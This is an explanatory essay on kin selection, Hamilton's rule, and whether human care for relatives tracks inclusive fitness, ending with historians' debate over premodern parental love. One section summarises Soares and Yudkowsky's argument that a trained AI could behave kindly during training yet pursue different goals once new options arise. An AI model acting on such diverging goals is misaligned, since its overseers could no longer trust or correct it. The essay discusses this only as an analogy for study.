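# Kin-directed investment in humans as evidence that evolved motivations track inclusive fitness

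## Kin selection and what it predicts about human care

Kin-directed investment is the food, time and money that people spend on their relatives, and the risks they take for them. People everywhere spend much of their effort this way, mostly on their own children, but also on siblings, grandchildren, nieces and nephews. Evolutionary biologists explain the pattern by kin selection, in which a trait spreads at least partly because it helps its bearer's genetic relatives reproduce. The theory predicts in some detail who should help whom, so human families can provide evidence of how closely people's evolved motives track what selection favoured. On one view, people want only proxies, things that were linked to reproductive success in the past and that they now pursue for their own sake.

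### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

An organism's fitness, in the simplest sense, is the number of surviving offspring it can expect to have. Much animal behaviour seems to lower the animal's own fitness. *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (Rubin 2024), a philosophical introduction to the subject, gives the example of the worker honeybee, who gathers pollen to feed her mother's larvae and never has young of her own. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another organism's, and at first glance selection should remove such behaviour.

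In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (1964), the English biologist W. D. Hamilton used parental care to explain how genes for helping relatives can spread. A gene that makes a parent feed its young spreads because each of the young has a one-half chance of carrying the same gene. A full sibling has the same chance of carrying it, and a half-sibling or grandchild has a one-quarter chance. The relationship between parent and child is special only in its closeness and what Hamilton called a "certain fundamental asymmetry".

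Relatedness, written *r*, is the chance that a gene in one person is also in another by recent common descent. Each line of descent connecting the two people contributes (½)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of parent–child links in the line, and *r* is the sum of these contributions. Full siblings have two lines of two links, one through the mother and one through the father, so *r* is ¼ + ¼ = ½. First cousins have two lines of four links, so *r* is 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

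| Relative | *r* | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 1 | more than 1 |
| Child, parent, full sibling | 0.5 | more than 2 |
| Grandchild, grandparent, half-sibling, niece, nephew, aunt, uncle | 0.25 | more than 4 |
| First cousin, great-grandchild | 0.125 | more than 8 |
| Second cousin | 0.031 | more than 32 |
| Stepchild, spouse, unrelated friend | about 0 | no benefit is large enough |

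Hamilton divided the effect of a helpful act on a relative's reproduction into two parts. A fraction *r* of the extra genes that reach the next generation are copies of the helper's own. The remaining 1 − *r* arrive in the proportions already present in the population, so they leave those proportions unchanged. Only the first part can make a gene for helping more common. The fact that all humans share the great majority of their genes therefore does not imply that everyone should be kind to everyone. Newcomers often make this inference, which *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection* (Dawkins 1979) lists as an error.

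The rule follows at once. Suppose that an act costs the helper *C* offspring and gives a relative *B* extra offspring. The helper's genes lose *C* and gain *rB*, so selection favours the act when

*rB* > *C*.

This is Hamilton's rule, and the last column of the table is the same inequality rearranged to show that the benefit must be more than 1/*r* times the cost. Hamilton wrote that among organisms that behave strictly as their genes dictate, "no one is prepared to sacrifice his life for any single person", yet everyone will do so to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reportedly made nearly the same remark as a joke before the theory existed (Birch and Okasha, 2015). Haldane's version, two brothers or eight cousins, is the break-even point, where *rB* equals *C* and selection favours neither helping nor withholding help.

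*Two Sides of the Same Coin?* (Webster, Cottrell and colleagues, 2012), a review of altruism and aggression among kin, illustrates the arithmetic with a drowning example. If you can save three drowning full siblings by giving up your own life, the benefit is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 1, so selection favours the rescue. For three first cousins, the benefit is only 3 × 0.125 = 0.375, so selection favours staying on the bank.

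The example treats all lives as equal, but in the rule *B* and *C* count future reproduction. A grandmother past childbearing who dies saving a small grandchild gives up little reproduction of her own, though she loses any help she could still have given to others, and the grandchild has a whole reproductive life ahead. If a young adult dies saving a grandmother, *r* is still 0.25, but *C* is very large and *B* is close to zero. *C* also depends on risk. If the swim carries a one-in-ten chance of death, *C* drops to 0.1, and saving even a single cousin from certain drowning (0.125) just satisfies the rule. Most help in families has a low *C*.

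Hamilton defined inclusive fitness as an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness (*r*), through relatives it helps. Many readers miss that this excludes offspring the individual owes to others' help. Rubin gives the example of an organism that has three offspring, one of them owed to a neighbour's help, and that causes the neighbour to have one extra offspring. Its inclusive fitness is 2 + *r* × 1, or 2.5 if the neighbour is a full sibling. Adding up all the children of all one's relatives would be wrong, because the same child would be counted several times. Rubin also distinguishes inclusive fitness, which is a measure of reproductive success, from kin selection, which is a process, because writers often confuse the two.

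Webster and colleagues note that a ground squirrel is more likely to give an alarm call, which can draw the predator to the caller, when close relatives are within earshot. But help between relatives is not by itself proof of kin selection. In *Kin selection: Fact and fiction*, Griffin and West warn that apparently altruistic acts may directly benefit the actor, and that competition between relatives can offset the gain from helping. Both cautions apply to people. A man who helps his brother may expect help in return, and two brothers who stand to inherit the same field are also rivals.

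### Parental investment

Hamilton's rule covers all relatives, while the concept of parental investment applies specifically to parents. Trivers (1972) introduced it in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, defining it as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving and reproducing but reduces the parent's ability to invest in other offspring.

The definition measures an investment by how much it takes from the parent's other young, present or future. Energy spent is a poor measure of this. A bird that drives a predator from the nest burns few calories but may well die, and Trivers counted that as a large investment. A large investment need not do the offspring much good. Courtship and fights over mates fall outside the definition. Some writers use the term more loosely. Sear, in a chapter on human parents, starts from any action that benefits an offspring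 at some loss to the parent. Trivers's narrower definition makes the trade-off explicit, since a year of breastfeeding, or a field given to the eldest son, is something that another child does not get.

A parent is equally related to all of its own children, so differences in *B* and *C*, rather than *r*, can explain why it would treat them differently. The same sack of grain may save a weak infant or do almost nothing for it, and giving it to that infant may barely affect the siblings in a good year but harm them greatly in a famine. The theory therefore predicts discriminative parental care, which varies with the child's relatedness, the child's prospects and the parent's resources. Since each child is related to itself by 1 and to a full sibling by only ½, children should also want more than parents are selected to give, which leads to parent–offspring conflict.

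People are as closely related to their full siblings as to their children, yet they mostly raise children. Rubenstein and Wrangham (1980), in *Why is Altruism towards Kin so Rare?*, argued that someone choosing between equally helpless siblings and offspring should choose the offspring, because the benefit of investing in other kin depends on what other individuals then do, and they may not act in the helper's interest. For example, if an uncle helps his sister's child, the child's parents may do less themselves.

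Humans nonetheless invest a good deal in other kin, which Trivers noticed as a complication for his own scheme. He suggested viewing a rich man who supports his siblings and their children as in effect a polygynist, with each contribution scaled down according to the man's relatedness to the recipient.

### Why help need not be proportional to relatedness

Kin selection does not imply that people should help relatives in proportion to *r*, giving a nephew half as much as a child. Dawkins counted this persistent mistake among his twelve misunderstandings of kin selection, and the primatologist Stuart Altmann criticised it in the same year. Textbooks have spread other misunderstandings. Park (2007), in *Persistent misunderstandings of inclusive fitness and kin selection*, examined ten social psychology textbooks and found at least one in each.

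Hamilton's rule gives the condition under which selection favors an act of help. How to divide help among several relatives is a separate problem, and the answer depends on how much each additional unit increases the recipient's fitness. Suppose a person has 100 units of food to divide between a child (*r* = 0.5) and a nephew (*r* = 0.25) who would benefit equally from equal shares. If *x* is the child's share and *b*(*x*) is the fitness benefit of a share of that size, the best division maximizes 0.5 × *b*(*x*) + 0.25 × *b*(100 − *x*).

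If returns are linear, so that every unit does the same good as the one before, each unit given to the child is worth twice as much as one given to the nephew, and the child should get everything. Hamilton's 1964 model gave the same result. He found that where the total amount of giving is fixed, selection tends to favour genes that restrict giving to the nearest relative. The model in effect assumed linear returns, because it treated an act as having the same effect whatever state the recipient is in.

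Real returns usually diminish. Trivers argued that returns on parental investment must do so, because otherwise species would not tend to settle on a fixed number of young per season. With diminishing returns, the helper should feed the child until the next unit would do as much good for the nephew, after weighting by *r*, and then divide further food to keep the weighted benefits equal. If benefit grows as the logarithm of the share, and the child has *x* of 100 units, a further unit is worth 0.5/*x* to the helper's genes through the child and 0.25/(100 − *x*) through the nephew. These are equal when *x* = 66.7. If benefit grows as the square root, they are equal when the child has four times as much as the nephew.

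| How benefit grows with the share | Child | Nephew |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, *x* | 100 | 0 |
| Slightly diminishing, *x*^0.75 | 94 | 6 |
| Square root, √*x* | 80 | 20 |
| Logarithm, ln *x* | 67 | 33 |
| Faster diminishing, −1/*x* | 59 | 41 |

Division in proportion to *r* results from assuming a logarithmic curve. Nobody knows the true curve for food, schooling or money in any human society, and there is no reason to expect one curve for all of them. But the child gets more than the nephew in every row.

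Even the prediction that closer kin receive more holds only if other things are equal. If the logarithmic curve stays the same but the child already has 100 units and the nephew has none, the best division of 100 new units is 33 to the child and 67 to the nephew. Kin selection is therefore consistent with an aunt giving more to a destitute nephew than to her own comfortable son.

Kin selection theory predicts that people will help closer relatives more than distant ones with similar needs, but not how much more. If people give a sibling 2.3 times as much as a cousin, the size of that ratio neither confirms nor refutes the theory. Because the prediction depends on need, defenders can too easily explain away an awkward result by supposing that the more distant relative needed the help more. Studies that vary relatedness while holding need, age and cost roughly constant are therefore much stronger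 evidence than raw comparisons.

### Evolutionary explanations and motives

None of this describes what goes on in a helper's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* notes that biologists call an act altruistic because of its effects on fitness, whatever the intention behind it, and that some of the most interesting cases occur in insects, which presumably have no conscious intentions. Hamilton was similarly careful, writing that each organism should appear "to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness".

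An evolutionary explanation of a behaviour covers why the tendency spread, while a motive is what moves the individual now. A mother gets up at night because her baby is crying and she cannot bear it. She is built to respond this way because ancestors who did so left more descendants, but she need never think about that. The two explanations are compatible, and people can be right about one and wrong about the other. Webster and colleagues similarly point out that inclusive fitness theory deals with the distant causes of helping and is not meant to specify nearer ones, such as how people detect kin or the emotional closeness they feel.

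People's care can track relatedness without their valuing it. Care tracks relatedness if it changes as relatedness changes, whatever the person has in mind. A person values relatedness if he or she cares about the genetic tie for its own sake. Hamilton's rule predicts that care will track relatedness, at least in the conditions in which the tendency evolved, but makes no prediction about whether people value it. A man could favour his genetic children over his stepchildren purely because he had known his genetic children since birth. Observing whom people help therefore gives direct evidence about tracking, but gives evidence about valuing only with further argument.

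### How far biologists agree on the theory

Inclusive fitness theory has serious critics. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson argued in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010) that ordinary models of natural selection explain insect societies without it. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply in *Nature* the following year. In *Dawkins on Nowak et al. and kin selection* (2011), published on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Dawkins complained that Edward Wilson had misunderstood kin selection for decades by treating it as a part of group selection.

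Researchers disagree about how generally Hamilton's rule holds. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, quotes positions ranging from "Hamilton's rule almost never holds" to the claim that inclusive fitness applies as widely as natural selection does. Much of this disagreement comes from how *B* and *C* are defined. If both are regression coefficients fitted to the observed outcomes, the rule is true of any population by algebra, but van Veelen shows that the coefficients may not describe the true effects. He generated artificial data for a trait with no social effects, in which fitness rose with the square of the trait and the true linear effect was zero. A linear model estimated that effect at 0.984, and the accounting equation still balanced. The rule is informative when the fitted model matches how traits actually affect fitness. According to van Veelen, there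 is consensus that the classical version's model does this for linear, independent effects. It can fail when effects interact, as when a boat needs two rowers and one brother's effort achieves nothing without the other's.

The other dispute is about whether individuals maximise inclusive fitness. Fromhage and Jennions (2018), in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, concluded that organisms can appear designed to maximise Hamilton's quantity only when the effects of interactions are additive. They proposed instead a sum that also credits an individual with the help it receives, known as "folk inclusive fitness". Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that the supposed failures of Hamilton's quantity come from stripping out too much of the social environment, and that the replacement gets its right answers when two errors cancel. They argue that it is a very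 useful approximation to treat selection as making organisms appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness. Rubin lists the definition and mathematical coherence of inclusive fitness among the questions that have caused debate.

The first dispute matters little for the human evidence. Nobody has measured *B* and *C* in units of fitness for a bequest or a grandmother's babysitting, and researchers test predictions about direction, such as more help for closer kin and less for kin whose relatedness is uncertain. Hamilton used the rule in a similar way. According to Frank (2013), in *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory*, he used it to form qualitative hypotheses, with population genetics as the primary truth behind it. The second dispute matters more because it affects what a person who valued inclusive fitness would be valuing. If the critics are right,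 an individual has no well-defined inclusive fitness wherever family members' efforts interact. The relatedness between two people is well defined even then.

### Predictions about people

Applied to humans, with need and cost held roughly equal, the theory yields these predictions:

- Parents invest more in genetic children than in stepchildren.
- Among their own children, parents invest according to the child's prospects and their own resources, and in extreme cases withhold care altogether. On one extension of the theory, parents in good condition favour sons and parents in poor condition favour daughters.
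- A man's care varies with his paternity confidence, how probable he thinks it is that he fathered the child, since doubt lowers the expected *r*. Where doubt is high, he may do better to invest in his sister's children.
- For the same reason, relatives on the mother's side invest more than relatives on the father's side.
- Help falls as relatedness falls, and the preference for close kin grows sharper as the help becomes more costly.
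- Parents and children disagree over how much each child should get, and half-siblings compete harder than full siblings.
- People recognise kin by cues that went with relatedness in the past, such as growing up together, so care should go astray where the cues and the genetic facts come apart.

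## Three views of what kin-directed care shows

Confirming all these predictions would not show what people want when they look after their relatives. Some writers think that love of kin is a proxy for fitness and that people do not value fitness itself. Others think that care follows relatedness closely enough to count as a partial success for natural selection. Many social anthropologists think that rearing and culture make kinship, and that genes explain little of it. Someone could hold more than one of these views, accepting the first about people's feelings and the second about their behaviour, and some scholars could be placed in both camps.

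### Kin love as a proxy

The best-known recent defender of the proxy view is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. In 2022 he replied to people who doubted his claim that humans do not maximise inclusive fitness. He agreed that people care a great deal about having children, an obvious objection to his claim, but said the two are compatible because loving one's children is different from wanting one's genes to spread.

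He supported this with offers that a true fitness maximiser would accept. In one, somebody replaces your enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that better serves survival and reproduction. In another, somebody kills you and turns your atoms into whatever would spread your particular genes most efficiently. Soares expects readers to find such offers abhorrent. These examples establish only that people have other values too, since a person who loves music would also refuse to die in exchange for more concerts. His remaining example goes further, because the children survive without their genes. He asks whether you would protest that moving your children from biological bodies to silicon destroyed almost everything of value.

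Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, developed this idea in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page titled *So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?* They imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with different molecular machinery. The person becomes immune to all illness and stays healthy for longer, with no change of personality and no harmful side effects. They expect that lots of parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and that nearly everyone would take it once it was cheap and proven, though some people might hold out at first. Those parents would have given up every genetic copy that kin selection theory counts, apparently without feeling much loss. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people like having children and families, but that most do not care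 about genetic fitness "in the deep sense".

This is a forecast of how parents would react, and nobody can test it yet. Even if it is right, parents who accepted the treatment might care a good deal about descent and not at all about DNA as a molecule, because the treated child is still the one they conceived and raised. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people may want to pass on some of their traits, and that a few may care deeply about their genes. They suspect, though, that some of those few mainly want to outcompete others, and would compete just as hard over DNA-free children.

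Yudkowsky and Soares, the main proponents of this view, call sex, fame and power "at best messy proxies for reproductive fitness", and they say that these proxies diverged from fitness only recently, on an evolutionary timescale. Critics and supporters sometimes compress the view into the stronger claim that humans care only about proxies unrelated to fitness. But a messy proxy is still related to fitness, or selection would not have favoured the desire for it. Love of one's own children is presumably one of the least messy proxies.

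The idea is older than the debate about AI. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) criticised fellow anthropologists who studied human behaviour by measuring its effects on reproduction. He argued that the mind cannot contain a general drive to reproduce. A mind whose basic rule was to maximise surviving offspring would be like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win", with no way of reaching that goal. Selection can instead produce many specific mechanisms, each responding to something that an ancestor could detect. In Symons's example of sexual attraction, men could not have evolved to detect a woman's age as such, only visible features that reliably went with age. Relatedness is also invisible, so the same reasoning applies to it.

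Symons went further and objected to describing maladaptive behaviour in modern environments as "off track". A hand with six fingers is off track because the human design specifies five, but he thought nothing in that design specifies maximising fitness. Evolution has no intentions either, so such behaviour does not depart from a goal that evolution set.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, described a split running through evolutionary biology. Researchers in what they called the correspondence programme look for a match between what organisms do now and what would maximise their fitness now. Tooby and Cosmides thought that any such match itself needs explaining. Organisms behave adaptively today only to the extent that present conditions resemble those in which their mechanisms evolved. They also thought that people mistakenly infer that organisms pursue fitness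 from the fact that selection favours it, partly because people like to think in terms of goals.

Tooby and Cosmides gave the example of the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from an early age and as adults showed little sexual interest in one another. They explained this by a mechanism that treats close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens attraction. The mechanism reduced incest among foragers, because the children one grew up with were often relatives, but in the kibbutz it ruled out suitable partners. On their account, the avoidance's current effect on fitness is irrelevant to explaining it. By the same logic, the fact that people favour their relatives is not by itself evidence that they are pursuing fitness.

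In a later chapter, Tooby and Cosmides wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky applied the phrase to taste in an essay on the website Read the Sequences. Human taste buds, he wrote, are adapted to a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people now live with cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

Writers on AI risk care about this because developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, much as selection kept the genes that left more copies. Soares compared AI with humans in an essay on the "sharp left turn", his term for the point at which an AI's abilities start to work in many new settings but its good conduct does not. Selection shaped apes for inclusive fitness, but when their descendants became able to reason about fitness, they invented condoms rather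 than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness. An AI trained to act kindly may similarly acquire motives that produce kind behaviour during training but lead elsewhere once it has new options. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a system to invent things that are to friendliness what birth control and DNA-free children are to genetic fitness. The comparison is much less alarming if people partly value relatedness itself, because selection would then have put some of what it selected for into human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that cared about people only a little would still be a disaster.

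### Care as a partial success for selection

Human behavioural ecologists study how people's behaviour affects their reproduction in the societies they actually live in. Their boldest statements are known largely through opponents who quoted them to refute them, so these statements may show the approach at its least careful. Symons quotes Crook and Crook, who studied Tibetan marriages in which a woman has several husbands, usually brothers. They took the central Darwinian prediction to be that humans are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success", and concluded that such marriages promote fitness in some circumstances. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that the variety of social systems comes from a single rule, such as maximising the number of offspring one rears to maturity. Symons quotes this suggestion too, as do Tooby and Cosmides.

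A more modest claim, which Symons takes from the biologist Richard Alexander, is easier to defend. Alexander granted in 1979 that culture obviously does not track the interests of the genes precisely, and claimed only that over history it has done so "much more closely than we might have imagined". According to Symons, researchers of this school also vehemently denied that people consciously strive for fitness, because they thought people pursue it better when unaware of doing so. So a defender of the approach need only claim that people behave roughly as selection would favour.

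Paul Turke, another of Symons's opponents, proposed consciousness as the mechanism for this. He argued that it evolved to handle the new social situations that culture keeps producing, by letting people imagine the consequences of different choices. That could explain how an aunt knows that paying school fees will help her niece, although none of her remote ancestors paid any. Symons objected that the proposal is too vague to test. Something in the mind must produce whatever adaptive behaviour people show, but counting their offspring does not reveal what it is. Symons also doubted that the Tibetan study tested any claim about the mind, because he thought Crook and Crook would hardly have concluded that people lack a disposition to learn adaptively if the marriages had turned out to lower fitness.

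The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who studied violence within families, provide much of the evidence for this view, though their work does not fit it exactly. Tooby and Cosmides list them among the researchers who study evolved mechanisms, and their work does not require anyone to have fitness as a goal. They claim that parental feeling discriminates in the directions that selection should favour, most famously in the treatment of stepchildren. In 2007, Dunbar and his colleagues went further, concluding from an experiment on how much effort people would make for relatives of different degrees that humans "behave in such a way as to maximize inclusive fitness". If people try harder for closer kin, their care tracks relatedness in that setting. To show that they maximise inclusive fitness, a researcher would also need to know how much harder they should try, and Hamilton's rule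 does not settle that.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, answers Soares directly in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023). He accepts that people are motivated by proxies but denies that this counts as a failure, a point he developed with the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). Cannell argues that a mind running on the human brain's roughly 20 watts could not work out from first principles which action would most increase the spread of its genes, and that a design which tried would fail miserably. The best available design, in his view, is a complicated set of desires that usually favor the spread of genes. On this account, a mother who adores her baby and never thinks about genes is what we should expect of a well-designed fitness-seeker.

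Cannell adds that selection did not rely on a single proxy, but gave people several drives towards having and raising children, each of which can fail in many individuals without much harm to the species. He also thinks that some people come close to wanting inclusive fitness itself, and gives the old nobility, with their talk of bloodlines and legacies, as an example. The example is weaker than he suggests, because a lord could also want an heir to inherit his land and rank.

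Cannell and Symons both think that a mind with a single instruction to spread its genes would work badly. Symons infers that people do not strive for fitness at all, while Cannell infers that selection got about as much as it could from a brain. Cannell judges by how things have turned out so far. He refuses to count forecasts that people will one day abandon their genes, because he thinks they assume what they are meant to prove. TekhneMakre replies that what people say and feel they want is evidence available today. He coined the term selection-misalignment for a process that selects for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another. The agent's pursuit serves what was selected for in the conditions where the process operated, but harms it outside those conditions. TekhneMakre also came to accept that evolution does not have goals as a person does, so it makes little sense to call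 humans misaligned with it. This is close to what Symons had said in 1990.

People on both sides also argue from birth rates, sperm banks and population growth. Such totals cannot show whether kin-directed behaviour in particular still serves fitness, as Tooby and Cosmides pointed out about population growth.

### Kinship as rearing and culture

Social anthropologists drew on their records of whom people in different societies treat as kin. Marshall Sahlins used those records in *The Use and Abuse of Biology* (1976) to argue against sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour by evolution. His general argument was that culture stands between human drives and institutions. The same motive appears in different institutions, and an institution can serve several motives, so nobody can infer a family system from human nature.

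He argued more specifically that no known system of marriage, residence or descent sorts people as kin selection would require, citing cases from New Guinea, the Sudan and the Pacific islands. He wrote that categories of near and distant kin "vary independently of consanguinal distance" (distance by blood), and that these categories organise what people do.

For example, in a society where people belong to their father's descent group, a man may live and farm with his father's brother's son and call him a brother. His mother's brother's son belongs to another group and may live a day's walk away. Both are his first cousins, with *r* = 0.125. The man's sister may move away when she marries, and her children, with *r* = 0.25, grow up among her husband's people while he helps lineage mates who share far fewer of his genes.

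Sahlins kept to this position for decades, though his reasons shifted. Shapiro's (2013) critical review quotes the 1976 book's phrase "a culturally variable system of meaningful categories" and notes that Sahlins later gave up Marxism for the sociologist Émile Durkheim's view that society comes before the individual. In *What Kinship Is – And Is Not* (2013), Sahlins defined kinship as "mutuality of being", a relationship in which another person's fate is an essential part of one's own. According to a review on the anthropology website Allegra Laboratory, Sahlins holds that culture, not biology, determines who stands in this relationship.

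David Schneider raised a similar objection against his own profession in *A Critique of the Study of Kinship* (1984). He argued that anthropologists had assumed that blood ties underlie kinship everywhere because their own European and American cultures treat blood as the real basis of family. The facts of reproduction might be only one of the conditions a kinship system has to adapt to, along with ecology, economy and demography. Ethnographers have described many peoples who attribute their closest bonds to living in the same house, working together or sharing food. Anthropologists call such bonds nurture kinship.

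Biologists replied that they would expect an imperfect match if relatedness is one influence among several. In the farming example, the lineage brother is still a first cousin, and the man is much more closely related to the people he calls kin than to the people he does not. Daly and colleagues wrote in 1997 that near and distant kin do not vary independently of blood distance, "not in any society on earth". Sahlins claimed that kin categories are independent of relatedness, but his examples show only that they depart from it.

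Maximilian Holland tried to reconcile the two sides in *Social Bonding and Nurture Kinship* (2012). He argued that many biologists and anthropologists had misread inclusive fitness theory as a claim about what triggers help in a living animal. In 1964 Hamilton had suggested that help could reach relatives in two ways. An animal might distinguish kin from others, or it might help whoever was nearby, which works if relatives seldom move far. Hamilton had also speculated about genes that recognise copies of themselves in other individuals. By 1987 he had dropped that idea and did not expect to find "an innate kin recognition adaptation" for social behaviour other than mating.

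Holland's evidence comes largely from other mammals. When researchers place unrelated young in the same litter, the young bond and cooperate as ordinary littermates do. Infant primates attach to any responsive carer, who in the wild is usually the mother or one of her relatives. Holland thinks human bonds form similarly, through food, warmth and a safe place to sleep. On this view, people evolved to bond with whoever looks after them, so the particular people they bond with depend on their upbringing.

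This leaves Holland closer to Tooby and Cosmides than to Sahlins, because in his account, as in theirs, early contact takes the place of a direct test of relatedness. Tooby and Cosmides describe a mechanism that uses contact to judge relatedness, whereas Holland thinks that familiarity creates the bond directly. He also concludes that biologists are wrong to predict that organisms will direct help to relatives, which seems to go too far. If nearness and care reliably picked out relatives in the past, help mostly went to relatives, and the prediction would have been right.

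### Four questions on which the views part

Evidence can decide between these views only where they predict different things, which they do on four questions. One is whether devotion to one's children is a general human disposition. The proxy and partial-success views both require this, because on either view selection must have built something that shows up in most parents in most societies. If parents in whole eras or cultures felt little for their children, the case for culture as the main cause would be much stronger. Widespread devotion would count against the strongest form of Schneider's and Sahlins's position, but not against Holland's, since he thinks all humans share the capacity to bond through care.

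It also matters whether care follows relatedness when role and contact are alike. Relatives usually live together, so ordinary observation cannot separate the effect of genes from the effect of a shared home. It helps to compare people who have the same role in the same household, such as a stepfather and a genetic father, or relatives whom someone sees equally often. If familiarity alone explains care, these comparisons should show little difference, while people who think care tracks relatedness expect some difference to remain. Any remaining difference might not be due to relatedness, because stepfamilies differ from other families in more than genes.

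A third issue is whether the mind responds to relatedness or to cues of it. In one sense it can only respond to cues, since nobody perceives relatedness directly and even a DNA test is a kind of cue. But researchers can ask what happens to people's feelings when a cue misleads. If a man loves a child he wrongly believes is his, his care has followed the cue. His reaction to learning the truth is more informative. If his feelings stay exactly as they were, they depended on the shared history. If they change, the belief about descent mattered to him either for its own sake or because of something connected to it, such as his partner's infidelity.

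The last question is what it takes to value something, which no experiment can answer alone. Soares's offers set a high bar, because they show that people will not sacrifice everything else for fitness, and hardly anyone treats any of their values that way. Cannell sets a low bar, on which people value a result if their wants reliably lead to it. The ordinary sense of valuing lies between these, and in that sense a person can value both friendship and sleep. A parent could likewise value the genetic tie to a child as one thing among many, and be willing to give it up for a large enough gain in the child's health but still be sorry to lose it. A parent could also value that tie without caring about inclusive fitness, which most people have never heard of.

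## Whether premodern parents loved their children

If devotion to one's children is a general human disposition, parents in past centuries should have had it too. Between 1960 and the late 1970s, several historians argued that European parents before about 1700 felt little for their young children, and that parental love as people now know it is a recent invention.

### The case for a modern invention

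The French historian Philippe Ariès started the argument in 1960 with the book translated as *Centuries of Childhood*, whose most quoted line is that in medieval society the idea of childhood did not exist. He relied heavily on art and, according to the encyclopedia article *History of Childhood*, held that medieval painters showed only one child, Jesus, and made him stiff and unchildlike. The French word translated as "idea" was *sentiment*, which is closer to "feeling", and Ariès warned readers not to confuse its absence with a lack of affection. But he also thought that parents could not let themselves become attached to infants who would probably die. He cited Montaigne, who wrote in the sixteenth century that he had lost two or three children in infancy with regret but without great sorrow.

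Lawrence Stone made a stronger claim about England. In *The Family, Sex and Marriage in England, 1500-1800* (1979, first published in 1977), he described a slow growth of affection within upper-class families that began between about 1500 and 1700. He thought parents who expected to lose children protected themselves by investing little feeling in them. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Stone held that parents could become truly attached only when better nutrition, hygiene and medicine reduced child deaths. He also noted that parents often gave a new baby the name of a dead sibling, and inferred that they did not see each child as a unique person.

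In *The Making of the Modern Family* (1975), Edward Shorter extended the argument to ordinary people and called good mothering an invention of modernisation. Much of his evidence came from France, where many families sent newborns to wet nurses in the countryside and a large share of the infants died. Lloyd deMause went furthest, claiming that the earlier the period, the more often adults killed, abandoned, beat and abused children.

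Most of this evidence has another plausible reading. The historian Geoffrey Elton pointed out that families dressed children in adult clothes for portraits and differently on other days. Parents who reused a dead son's name may have been honouring him, or the grandfather after whom they named both boys. Many mothers who used wet nurses worked long hours and could not earn a living while nursing. In the eighteenth century, staff at London's Foundling Hospital kept scraps of cloth or small tokens with the records of babies left there by their mothers, so that a mother could identify her child if she was ever able to come back.

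Historians often took a lack of evidence of feeling to mean that there had been no feeling. Verso Books' *Reconceptualizing Family History, Part II* criticizes Stone for this and for using sensational press accounts and court cases to describe everyday family life. Alan Macfarlane, who had studied the seventeenth-century clergyman Ralph Josselin, also complained that Stone had misused that study. Josselin looks cold if one quotes only his diary entry on the death of his ten-day-old son, which says that the family's affections were not yet used to the child. But when his eight-year-old daughter Mary died two years later, he wrote about her at length and with great tenderness.

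The timing is also a problem for Stone's argument. About 150 of every 1,000 English infants still died in their first year at the end of the nineteenth century, long after parents, by his account, had come to love their children.

### Diaries, inquests and letters

Linda Pollock wanted sources in which parents wrote about their own children, so she examined diaries and autobiographies from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century for *The forgotten children* (Pollock, 1981), a doctoral thesis that became a book in 1983. Leites (1986), reviewing the book, gives the sample as 496 British and American diaries and autobiographies and 27 unpublished British manuscripts. Pollock counted every passage about children and checked whether, for example, writers recorded more cruelty in one period than in another.

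She found an affectionate relationship between parents and children in the vast majority of families. Parents had a concept of childhood and were neither indifferent nor generally cruel, and newspapers condemned child abuse before Britain had a specific law against it. Parents gradually lost control over their children's careers and marriages, and discipline became harsher in the early nineteenth century, so the treatment of children did not improve steadily.

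Leites objected that Pollock had attacked a claim Ariès never made. Ariès meant that medieval people had no separate, protected world for children, not that they saw no difference between a six-year-old and an adult. This is fair to Ariès, but it does not answer Pollock's evidence on affection, which still bears on the claims Stone and Shorter made about it. A more serious problem is that diaries mostly record the feelings of educated people. The encyclopedia article *Child Rearing and Childhood* points out that the feelings of peasants and labourers must remain largely a matter of conjecture. People who wrote about their children may also have been fonder of them than people who did not.

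Barbara Hanawalt's *The Ties That Bound* (1986) examines English peasant families using coroners' inquests into accidental deaths. These records are useful because nobody wrote them to display feeling. In 1298, for instance, an Oxford coroner recorded the death of a woman who had escaped from a fire and gone back in for her baby. Inquests also record small children dying in wells and hearths while their parents worked, which may reflect poverty as much as carelessness.

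Nicholas Orme's *Medieval Children* (2001) is the leading study for England. Works in Progress' *Did medieval people love their children* draws on it to describe Katherine, a daughter of Henry III who was disabled, never learned to speak and died at three. A chronicler wrote that her mother, Queen Eleanor, fell sick with grief and that neither medicine nor company helped. The same essay estimates that feeding a child cost about 15 percent of an average income, and reports that parents generally paid for apprenticeships and seldom received support in old age in return. Parents who spent this much were at least not indifferent, though Orme's examples of parental feeling come mostly from townspeople, gentry and clergy.

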